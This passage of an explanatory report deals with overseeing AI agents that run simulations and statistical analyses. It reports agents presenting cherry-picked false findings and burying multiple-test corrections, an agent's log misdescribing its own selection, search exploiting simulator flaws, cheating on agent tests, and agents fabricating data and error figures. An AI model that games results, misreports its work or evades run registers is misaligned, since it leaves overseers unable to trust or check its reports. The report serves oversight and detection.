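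In a less successful example from the same study, the system fitted an epidemic model to COVID-19 data from each of eight American counties, covering March to August 2020. It used the first 60 percent of the data for fitting and the rest to test its predictions. The audit checked that the population stayed constant, no group became negative and total deaths never fell, and all eight models passed. Yet six of them missed the 10 percent target for the timing of the peak. The one for Wayne County, Michigan, was off by 22 percent, which would be about three weeks for a peak on day 100.

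The solver worked correctly, but the model had no way to represent when public health restrictions began, and finer time steps couldn't supply that information. Models that an expert calibrated by hand using the dates of the restrictions missed the target in only two counties.

A simulation can match measurements under one set of conditions and still be wrong, because two errors can cancel. It is better to compare simulation and measurements under several conditions, including some close to those the decision depends on.

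Chiang and He's final graphene models from both assistants passed all six stages, with mass balances accurate almost to rounding error. Yet the activation energy for depositing carbon is 68.7 kilojoules per mole in GPT's models and 154 in Claude's. Lowering the furnace temperature by 100 kelvin would reduce the rate constant for deposition by about 42 percent in GPT's models and 71 percent in Claude's. Nobody has calibrated either activation energy for this reactor, and the assistants proposed the values for the competing reaction that removes graphene. Growing graphene at two furnace temperatures and measuring the rates would help decide between the two activation energies.

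## Accounting for the runs that were not reported

Chiang and He had both of their graphene models, so they could see that the two disagreed about temperature. An overseer who received only one would have found that it passed every test. The same problem arises when an agent makes several runs and reports only one, because tests on the reported run can't show how many other runs there were or why the agent chose this one.

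### Reruns that depend on the answer

Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether one more nurse would shorten the average wait in its emergency department by at least 10 minutes. The agent simulates the department with and without the nurse. Patients arrive at random, so each attempt averages ten pairs of runs with different random seeds. This log is invented:

| Attempt | What the agent changed | Its reason | Minutes saved |
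|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | First try | Crashed |
| 2 | Supplied a missing file | To fix the crash | 6.1 |
| 3 | Used new random seeds | To check stability | 7.9 |
| 4 | Left out the first five days | The simulated department starts empty | 9.2 |
| 5 | Raised arrivals by 5 percent | Demand is growing | 11.4 |

The agent reports that the nurse saves 11.4 minutes. Attempt 2 is a legitimate rerun, because the agent would have fixed the crash whatever the answer was. The later changes also have reasonable justifications, and leaving out the first days is probably an improvement. But the agent stopped as soon as the answer passed 10 minutes. If attempt 2 had given 11.4 minutes, the agent would probably have made none of these later changes.

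A useful test is whether the agent would have made the same rerun after the opposite result. Refining a mesh passes if the agent continues until the estimated error falls below a limit set in advance, but not if it stops at whichever mesh gives the answer it hoped for. Even discarding crashed runs can fail the test. If a simulation of a hospital department tends to crash when the department is crowded, the remaining runs will underrepresent crowded conditions.

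Debugging can bias results in the same way. Suppose 40 of 100 simulations contain an error, and half of the errors raise the answer by 10 percent while the other half lower it by 10 percent, so they cancel out on average. An agent that expects high values investigates only the low results and fixes all 20 errors there. Every fix is correct, but the average is now 2 percent too high. An agent takes the same risk if it reruns outliers in an economic simulation but never reruns results it expected.

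A model can leave runs out of its report without intending to deceive. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta interpret experiments on product changes. In some sessions, the agent recommended dropping readings from unfavorable days. Some staff invited this, for example by asking whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. Daley and colleagues attribute the behavior to the agent's eagerness to help people who want positive results.

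### What extra tries do to a result

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a single test of an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

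Picking the best result misleads even if nobody calculates a p-value. If ten setups are equally good and their results differ only because of random noise, the best result will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one false positive | Average height of the best result above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 standard deviations |
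| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 |

Tries that share data or random seeds are usually correlated, which makes the inflation smaller. Stopping early has a similar effect to picking the best try. An agent that tests its results after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops at the first significant result, has a false positive rate of about 14 percent instead of 5 percent.

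An agent's results can vary enough between runs for the unreported ones to matter. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave an agent the same machine-learning task four times. Three runs improved on the existing method, by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 percent, and the fourth did 0.3 percent worse. The average gain is about 0.5 percent, so someone who saw only the best run would expect nearly twice as much. On another task, the agent had the crucial idea in only two of four runs. Taking the best run is a sensible way to find such an idea, but that run's result is a poor estimate of how well the idea works.

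Retesting the winner of a search on new random seeds can show whether it won by luck. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that tunes controllers for spacecraft and similar systems. Before the agent's search, the software measures how much the baseline's score varies between seeds. After the search, the software reruns the top few candidates on seeds not used in the search. It accepts a candidate only if its new score beats the baseline by at least twice this variation and it meets the safety limits on every new seed.

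### Significant findings in data with no effect

The best measurement of selection by agents comes from data analysis rather than simulation. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, generated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment-support program. Each had 2,000 participants at four sites, half randomly assigned to the program. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any outcome.

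The researchers asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. In the prompt, they encouraged the agents to explore, but also told them to discuss the finding's exploratory nature and the alternatives they had considered.

| Agent | Reported a significant finding | Corrected it for multiple tests | Opened the report without a concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
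| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 96% | 35% |

The last two columns give shares of the significant findings, all of which were false. If the 18 outcomes were independent, an agent that tested each one once and reported the best result would find something significant in about 60 percent of datasets. The outcomes are related, so the rate here would probably be lower. The agents' higher rates therefore suggest that they also searched through subgroups and different versions of the analysis.

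Most of the agents disclosed that they had run many tests. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models stated a median of 312 to 378 tests per report and nearly always calculated a corrected p-value. But they never returned the corrected value as the p-value for the finding, and only 7 to 25 percent of the reports gave the correction in the opening. An overseer who reads only the first paragraph or a results file would usually miss the correction.

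Reviewing the reported analysis doesn't reveal the selection either. In a second experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a well-known study that compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding from any analysis it could justify. An AI reviewer judged 98.5 percent of GPT-6-Luna's analyses to be methodologically sound. Yet the agents chose a given measure of employment, or a given way of handling restaurant chains, at least twice as often when it produced the most significant result as when it didn't.

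### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues correct for unreported runs by measuring how strongly an agent's choice depends on the result. They can measure this because an agent, unlike a human researcher, has no memory of its earlier work after a reset.

Their worked example uses survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. They gave GPT-6-Luna a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six survey questions and chose the one about government support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale for each additional 10 percentage points in a country's immigrant share (p = 0.0123). In its log, the agent described running the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

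To test that description, the researchers drew random subsamples of 16 countries and ran the agent's finished code on each. They sorted the subsamples by whether the analysis gave a p-value of 0.0123 or less. They then gave 500 subsamples of each kind to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and counted how often the copies chose the same analysis.

The copies chose it on 79 of the 500 favorable subsamples (15.8 percent) and 32 of the 500 others (6.4 percent). If there were no effect, a p-value this small would occur only 1.23 percent of the time, so the overall chance of choosing this analysis is

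0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 ≈ 0.0652

The *selection multiplier* is the chance of choosing the analysis on favorable data divided by the overall chance:

0.158 / 0.0652 ≈ 2.42

Multiplying the original p-value by it gives the corrected one:

0.0123 × 2.42 ≈ 0.030

A multiplier of 1 would mean the result had no influence on the choice. Here the agent was more than twice as likely to choose the analysis when its result looked good, despite what the agent wrote in its log. The finding remains significant after the correction, so selection doesn't always make a result worthless.

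Counting the agent's tests is not a good substitute for the replay method. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gives 0.053. The count also depends on the data, and the same agent reported from 6 to 194 tests on different subsamples. Finally, the count leaves out analyses that the agent would have run if the data had looked different.

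On the datasets with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98 percent to 5.1 percent, using 640 replays per dataset. But when the researchers added a real effect on employment, the correction detected it only 49.5 percent of the time with 240 replays, compared with 79 percent for a test chosen in advance. When the question allows it, fixing the analysis beforehand therefore takes less computation and is more sensitive.

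The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. Time series and maps need a different method.
- The prompt doesn't change in response to the data. If a person sees a result and asks for another look, the replays don't capture that choice.
- The p-value would have been valid if someone had fixed the analysis in advance.
- The agent's code is correct, and the agent describes accurately what it did and whether two analyses match.
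- The agent is at least as selective on the small subsamples as on the full data. More replays can't fix a mismatch here.
- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough to count. On 19 of the 99 datasets with no effect, no replay chose the original analysis again, so there was nothing to estimate.

The guarantees also hold only approximately unless the dataset and the number of replays are large.

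### Evidence that agents resist

Agents don't always report results selectively. In the minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It usually declined to lead with the most compelling result, and in one run it explained that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks "would overstate the evidence". But the same model reported false findings in 74 percent of the datasets with no effect, so an overseer can't assume good behavior on one task will carry over to the next.

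Telling an agent what to believe also seems to have little effect on its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) 20 times each on a question about immigration and social policy that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. They then repeated the runs with a prompt saying that the analyst believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely changed for either agent, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Human teams opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

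A blunter prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Again the estimates changed little. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19 to 26 percent, which is within the range of chance. But the number of runs in which Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 without the instruction to 18 of 20 with it. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5.

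Claude Code mostly did this without openly lowering its standards. In 12 of the 20 runs with the instruction, its plan contained no rule for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support. Without the instruction, nine plans had no such rule, and only two of those runs ended in support. An overseer who reads a conclusion should therefore look for the rule behind it and check that the agent wrote the rule first.

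These findings conflict less with those of Gunsilius and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every estimate the agents produced, about 53 per run for Claude Code. Gunsilius and colleagues looked only at the finding the agent chose to present. An agent can produce a balanced set of estimates and still present an unrepresentative one as its main finding.

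Newer models may also resist some kinds of pressure that worked on older ones. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents political personas and found that the agents tended to report results that matched them. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna no agent reported a significant result in its persona's favor. GPT-6-Luna also had the 98 percent rate of false findings, so a model that ignores a political persona can still produce false findings when asked for something compelling.

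The most encouraging evidence comes from longer projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results, although most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed had expected them to cherry-pick. The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive.

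This is limited evidence, because there were only two papers and the agents knew that someone would evaluate them. One reviewer, who had worked on the same question, thought the results came from "post hoc choices". The agents also dropped their claims after tests too small to settle them, and giving up after one weak negative test also lets the result decide when to stop.

A negative result can be as selective as a positive one. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make defensible choices. The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second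 reported no evidence of a relationship, with a p-value of 0.855.

The two results are compatible, because in the same units the second agent's 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. Before accepting that a factor makes no difference, an overseer should ask how large an effect would have to be for the analysis to detect it.

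### What carries over to simulators

The replay method uses subsamples because nobody can easily collect a new survey of 46 countries. A simulator, however, can produce new data at any time. If an agent may have picked a lucky seed, the overseer can run the reported configuration on new seeds and needs no statistical correction.

For the same reason, a small p-value means little in a simulation. Suppose the extra nurse saves only nine seconds in the simulated hospital, and the saving varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Ten pairs would be too few to detect such a small effect. With 10,000 pairs, the random error in the average shrinks to 1.8 seconds. The saving is then five times the error and highly statistically significant, but nine seconds don't matter to the hospital.

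Running more seeds can't reduce the uncertainty from the configuration. In the invented log, raising arrivals by 5 percent added about 2 minutes to the saving, and it would probably still do so after a million runs. Changing only the seed would also have been unlikely to produce the reported figure. If the true saving were 6 minutes and each attempt had a random error of about 1 minute, the best of ten attempts would average 7.5 minutes. In the Italian vaccination study, the peak number of hospital beds likewise depended mostly on the vaccination rate the agent chose.

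An overseer can still replay the agent by giving the original request to 20 fresh copies, letting each build its own configuration, and seeing where the reported result falls among theirs. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* does something similar when it compares a reported analysis with the others that agents could have run on the same data. If the reported saving is larger than all 20 others, the overseer should ask what is different about the configuration that produced it.

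The comparison depends on which copies of the model are included. Adding copies with an unusual prompt shifts the range of results, which can make the same reported result look normal. Copies of one model can also share a mistake, as independent drafts of a specification can.

An overseer can also borrow the idea of data with no effect. Someone disables the extra nurse in a copy of the hospital simulator, so that adding one changes nothing, and gives the agent the usual request. If the agent still reports a saving, its other reports deserve less trust. The test would be rough because the agent may notice that something is wrong. In early trials, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when the description of the data didn't match a subsample, and spent part of their time trying to reconcile the two.

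The number of practical replays depends on the simulator. The sessions in the Italian vaccination study's cost comparison typically cost about a dollar each, so 20 replays would cost about $20, and even 640 would be feasible for an important decision. For the twelve-hour battery electrolyte simulation, 640 replays would take 320 days on a single processor. Slow simulations also limit how much an agent can search, although it can still try many configurations in short test runs first.

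### A plan, a register and all the results

Selection is easiest to prevent before the first run. Researchers in psychology and medicine do this through *preregistration*, publicly committing to a hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for extending it to experiments in which language models replace human participants. Like many simulations, these experiments have many adjustable settings and cost very little to repeat.

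Vaccaro shows that the settings can reverse the result of a test of anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as proof that the finding is robust. When an agent reports that its conclusion held in three configurations, the overseer should ask how many it tried.

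For a simulation, the plan adds a list of runs to the specification. It should state:

- which parameter values the agent will try, and how many seeds it will use for each
- when the agent will stop
- what it will do with runs that crash or don't converge
- how the results will decide the answer
- which reruns it may make without asking, such as fixing a missing file

Researchers using Vaccaro's template also report the history of their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. An agent's trial runs belong in the plan for the same reason, since the agent may have chosen a parameter value only because it worked well in a trial.

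A plan shouldn't stop an agent from following up on something unexpected. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open scientific problems, revised its rules to allow for this. An early version of a task on laser beams crossing in a plasma warned against adjusting the planned grid of parameter values after seeing results. The revised version lets the agent add points to locate a boundary more precisely, but not remove points to hide unfavorable results. The agent must disclose any change and report every random seed it used.

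Someone then has to check that the agent kept to the plan, and the agent's own account isn't enough. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarizes a study by Owen in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules. Outsiders often can't check, since *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that random seeds or a record of runs had been released for only 38 percent of 24 autonomous research systems.

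A *run register* accounts for unreported runs by recording every run automatically, where the agent can't edit or delete the records. The simplest way to build one is to let the agent start the simulator only through a small program that the agent can't change. Before each run, the program saves the time, the complete configuration, the seed and the agent's reason for the run. Afterwards it saves the output and notes whether the run finished, keeping crashed and abandoned runs in the register.

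The register is complete only if the agent has no other way to run the simulator. Many simulators are free to download, and an agent that can install software could set up a second copy, perhaps just for a quick test. Comparing the computing time in the register with the total time the machine was busy would reveal most such runs.

A register also makes routine audits possible. Daley and colleagues now check finished sessions for three warning signs: a search across measures or time periods for something significant, exclusions made after seeing the data, and experiments that continued after someone had seen the results. A program could look for similar patterns in the register, such as a series of changes that ends as soon as the result crosses the target.

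The overseer also needs the plan, because the register can't show what the agent would have done if the early results had been different. In the hospital example, an agent that got 11.4 minutes on its first working attempt would leave a register with a single successful run, and nobody could tell that it would have kept going after a result of 6.1 minutes.

With both in place, the agent can report all its results instead of one. It would tell the hospital that adding the nurse saves about 6 to 9 minutes at current demand, depending on the seeds and on whether the first five days count, and about 11 minutes if arrivals rise by 5 percent. The hospital would then know that adding the nurse probably won't meet the 10-minute target today, and that the decision depends on how fast demand is growing.

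## When a search finds a flaw in the simulator

A complete run register would show the hospital how many setups the agent tried, but not whether the best one's simulated score was accurate. When an agent searches through designs or strategies for a high simulated score, the winner is often one that scores better in the simulator than it would in reality. Rerunning it with new random seeds doesn't help, because the simulator has the same flaw in every run.

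### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Suppose an agent compares two brackets. Bracket A really holds 100 kilograms and bracket B holds 95. The simulator is right on average, but each of its figures is equally likely to be 10 kilograms too high or 10 too low. That gives four equally likely cases:

| Simulated A | Simulated B | Winner | Error in the winner's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 105 | A | +10 |
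| 110 | 85 | A | +10 |
| 90 | 105 | B | +10 |
| 90 | 85 | A | −10 |

The simulator overestimates the winner in three of the four cases, by an average of 5 kilograms across all four. In the third case, the agent also picks the weaker bracket. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with describing this effect, the *optimizer's curse*. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, and the same happens when an agent picks the best of many noisy runs.

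*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a rule for estimating how much of a winner's lead is real. If half of the variation in scores comes from real differences between candidates and half from error, about half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real.

A flaw in a simulator can do more damage than this rule suggests, because simulators tend to be accurate for ordinary designs and badly wrong for a few strange ones. Suppose a simulator quadruples the score of one design in 1,000. Someone who tests ten designs will probably miss the flaw, but a search through 5,000 random designs has a 99 percent chance of including at least one affected design. An AI search may find one sooner, because it builds new candidates from the ones that scored well.

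### Solar panels that floated

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) describe a search that repeatedly found flaws in the simulator. They wanted arrangements of solar panels that would collect more energy than a flat panel covering the same roof. Upright panels catch more morning and evening sun, but they also shade one another.

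The simulator follows the sun over Boston on 21 June 2011 in six-minute steps. It divides each panel into small cells and traces a ray from the centre of each cell toward the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shade. A language model wrote programs that generate panel layouts, and the search kept modifying them to increase the total energy collected over the day.

The first search found structures about four times as good as the flat panel. Some of their panels hung in mid-air, which the simulator allowed because it calculates light but not weight. Antigravity, a Google coding agent that reviewed the results with a human expert, identified the problem and proposed a new check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves on to every panel that shares a corner with one it has already reached. If there are any panels it can't reach, the structure's score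 takes a heavy penalty.

The researchers then repeated the search, and it again produced very high scores. The new structures consisted of slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The simulator didn't register that the upper panels in a stack blocked sunlight from the lower ones, so it counted the same light several times. Ray tracers often ignore hits very close to a ray's starting point so that rounding errors don't make a panel shade itself, which may be why the simulator missed the shading across such small gaps. The researchers added a penalty for overlapping panels.

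Other structures placed panels outside the permitted box, where nothing shaded them. The evaluator now scores any layout with a corner outside the box as zero.

| Design | Panel area allowed, relative to the flat panel | Daily energy (mW·h) | Relative to the flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the fixes* | | | |
| Floating tiers | Not stated | Not stated | About 4 |
| *After the fixes* | | | |
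| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1 |
| High Table | 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open Cube (human design from 2012) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| Cavity Fin | 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The paper gives no score for the slivers.

A hand calculation would have cast doubt on the first result without anyone looking at the design. No structure can absorb more direct sunlight than enters the box around it. Over that day, a cube on the roof intercepts about 2.2 times as much direct sunlight as the roof alone, because light also enters through the sides. The flat panel reflects about a sixth of its light, so even a perfect absorber filling the cube would collect only about 2.6 times as much as the flat panel. Floating panels alone can't explain a score of four unless some of them were outside the cube. The simulator was probably also counting some light twice, and a check for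 floating panels wouldn't fix that.

(The paper's text gives the box a height of 10 metres and a width of 20. The instructions to the language model allow a height of 20, and the scores after the fixes are possible only in the taller box.)

All the designs in the lower part of the table are below the limit of 2.6, but that doesn't establish how they rank. The Cavity Fin beats the Open Cube by 2.9 percent, and it came out of a search that favours designs that benefit from any remaining error in the simulator. Brenner and colleagues report no test in a second simulator and no physical model, so a small error in the Cavity Fin's favour could account for its whole lead.

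### Flaws in a physics engine and a learned game

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one account, two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with boxes, ramps and walls they could move. The setup let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders exploited a flaw in how the simulator handles contact. They pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

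In another case, the simulator was itself a neural network, which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained in *World Models* to imitate a scene from the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The imitation was flawed when its randomness was set low, because its monsters never threw a fireball. A player trained in that version survived there for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the real game it survived for an average of 193, slightly worse than the 210 of a player that moved at random.

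The remedy was to make the imitation more random, so that a strategy couldn't rely on one particular mistake. A player newly trained in this version survived for 918 steps in the imitation but 1,092 in the real game. Still more randomness made the imitation too hard to learn from, and survival in the real game fell to 753 steps.

### Checking a winner in a second simulator

A second simulator helps most when it is unlikely to have the same flaws as the first. *SimEX* (2026), which tests robot controllers, pairs simulators with different physics code, contact handling, object models and parameters. The coding agent can't inspect the second simulator's source code or internal state, so it can't tailor a controller to hidden quirks. Rerunning the same simulator with a different seed or solver tolerance is a much weaker test.

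In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a blood vessel open. Expanding the stent strains the bends in the struts, where damage usually begins. Each design's score was a high percentile of these strains, and each simulation took about two hours.

To save time, the search used a reduced model that simulated the stent's expansion but not the earlier step of crimping it onto a balloon. The researchers then tested one of the agent's designs in a model the agent never saw, which covered the whole process and included damage to the metal. Each run of this full model took 17 to 39 hours.

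The redesign had 25 percent less strain than the original in the reduced model, and 14 percent less in the full one. Its most damaged spot had 63 percent less damage at full expansion. But more of its metal passed the threshold at which small voids start to merge (8.6 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the original), and crimping it took about 16 percent more force. The redesign therefore seems to be a real improvement, but a smaller one than the search score suggested, and not on every measure.

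Not all of the lost gain is evidence of an exploited flaw, because the full model also simulated a different alloy and an extra step. The agent's best later design improved the search score by 32 percent, but it hasn't been tested in the full model, so that figure shouldn't be taken as the gain in a real deployment.

Testing a search's winner in a second simulator can also show that it doesn't work at all. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained two walking controllers in each of nine versions of a learned simulator, then ran them in a separate physics model. Three of the nine versions produced controllers that could walk. The two controllers from each version always had the same result, which suggests that the outcome depended on the simulator and not on luck in training.

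Two simulators can still leave out the same thing. A second ray tracer would probably have exposed the stacked solar panels but not the floating ones, because it wouldn't calculate weight either.

### Cheaper tests, and a more expensive one

*Perturbing* the winning design means changing it slightly and simulating it again. Moving every solar panel by a random millimetre should hardly affect a sound design, but it would probably ruin one that depends on submillimetre gaps. Starostina and colleagues made the struts of four stent designs a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, then rebuilt and remeshed the designs. The strain scores changed by at most 0.003, whereas the agent's best design had lowered the score from 0.1604 to 0.1085, so its improvement didn't come from the quirks of one mesh. Perturbation misses flaws that affect a whole family of designs, such as panels that float without support,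 because they still float after moving by a millimetre.

A finer grid can expose a design whose good score depends on the size of the simulator's cells. A program that decides where to put material in a part may produce a checkerboard of solid and empty squares. *STORX* (2026), which describes software for such problems, explains that common simulation methods overestimate the stiffness of this pattern. The overseer should keep the design fixed and refine only the grid, because repeating the search on a finer grid may just produce a checkerboard with smaller squares.

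Looking at the design would have exposed the floating panels at once. It also helps to check quantities that aren't part of the score. Starostina and colleagues gave the original stent to Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes parts to reduce stress. Tosca cut the stress it was targeting by 39 percent, but strain built up in neighbouring areas that it couldn't reshape. One spot reached about 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data. Above the highest strain in that data, the simulator held stress constant however much the strain increased.

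A strange design can still be correct. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for quantum optics experiments, and it returned a state with 10 dimensions of entanglement when he had thought nine was the maximum. According to Dharna and colleagues, he and his supervisor took several days to work out that the program had reinvented a technique from the early 1990s. The result was real, and it led to new theory that other groups have since tested in the laboratory. An overseer should therefore ask where the gain comes from before accepting or rejecting a surprising design.

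The most convincing test is to build the design, provided that someone measures more than the score. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller that kept the plasma stable in a real fusion reactor. It used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The controller's objective didn't include strain. The physicists asked the team not to use it again, and the team retrained it without those coils. A small model of a solar structure would be much safer to test, but it should stand next to an Open Cube, because a 2.9 percent lead would be hard to confirm from measurements taken on different days.

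### Does patching ever end?

Every repair in the solar study came after somebody noticed an exploit. A skeptic could argue that the next search will find a flaw nobody has noticed, and that better AI models will find subtler ones. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that retraining models after each exploit is discovered can't reliably stop them from finding others.

Measurements outside physics support the concern. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a system that looks for ways to cheat on tests of AI agents. Patches almost always stopped the original exploit, but when the system attacked the patched tests again, its rate of successful cheating fell by more than half on only four of them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so new loopholes kept accumulating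 over 100 rounds.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to repair the cause of a simulator flaw instead of its symptoms. It describes robots that correctly placed an object in a container, but the simulator then threw the object out. In one case a can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while the robot wasn't touching it. The researchers replayed recorded episodes exactly, changing one solver setting at a time, and traced the problem to a fixed threshold in the physics engine PhysX. The threshold made the engine report an overlap of about two centimetres between objects that weren't touching, and then force them apart.

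Limiting how fast the engine can push objects apart treats only the symptom, and it lowered one robot controller's success rate on five container tasks from 90 to 78 percent, apparently because some tasks need the faster response. Correcting the threshold, which caused the problem, cut the number of faulty episodes in the benchmark's own demonstrations from 18 to 1 on one task and from 6 to 0 on another. This flaw penalized good behavior instead of rewarding bad designs, but replaying with one change could locate either kind.

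Some repairs remove a whole class of exploits. To prevent checkerboards, engineers use a filter that averages the material over neighbouring cells, and *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) discusses proofs that suitable filters stop the pattern from persisting as the grid gets finer. Checking designs against a physical limit can catch an even wider range of exploits. Rejecting every solar structure that collects more light than enters its box would catch any large optical exploit, including ones nobody has thought of, but not one that inflates the result by only a few percent.

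The simulator can also have flaws, as long as the overseer has good evidence that this particular winner doesn't depend on one. The search can therefore stop when its winner passes a test that played no part in the search. If the winner fails and the agent uses the result to improve the next design, that test has become part of the search, and the next winner may score too well on it as well as in the simulator. An overseer who expects several rounds should keep at least one test, preferably a physical one, for the final design.

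## Tracing each reported number back to a run

Even when a design passes its final test, the overseer sees only a few figures in a report, so somebody has to confirm that those figures came from the test. The agent may have reported a number it never computed, used a calculation that takes less compute than the one requested, or run the right simulation and misread the output.

### Numbers that no run produced

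*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to write the simulation code from scratch and reproduce the results. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34 percent overall and 21 percent for the accuracy of its data. No agent got any task right from start to finish.

In several tasks, agents fabricated data in much the same way. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, then hit an error or a calculation that wouldn't converge or took too long. It then filled the required data files with values from simplified formulas, typed-in constants or hand-fitted curves instead of looking for the cause.

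One of these tasks concerned chains of interacting quantum particles. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so physicists use the density matrix renormalization group, a method that keeps only the most important states. It builds up the chain in a warm-up stage and then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the result. The agent's code appeared to have all these parts, but its sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures drew exponential decay curves from constants the agent had typed in, without using the simulation's output. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

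The problem was hard to see in the finished files because they had the right format. Two quick checks would have exposed it. One is to read the figure script to see whether it ever opens a file that the simulation wrote. The other is to change a physical parameter and rerun everything, because a curve whose values were typed into the script won't change.

The task instructions had explicitly prohibited hard-coded output. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from such rules during long sessions. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and they don't say how often fabrication happened. In Kumar and colleagues' molecular dynamics benchmark, the fabrication rates were 1 and 6 percent of failed attempts.

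An agent can also fabricate its own measure of success. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) tested 15 agent configurations on eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, several of which ask for a fast approximation to computationally intensive simulations of merging black holes. On four of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted stub models with error figures it had typed in. Another model, Hy3 Preview Free, produced placeholders instead of working models. The researchers' diagnostic script checks for stub files and for arithmetic patterns in the reported errors. For example, if the errors of 20 supposedly different models fall by exactly 0.01 from one model to the next, the agent did not measure them.

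### A cheaper calculation in place of the one requested

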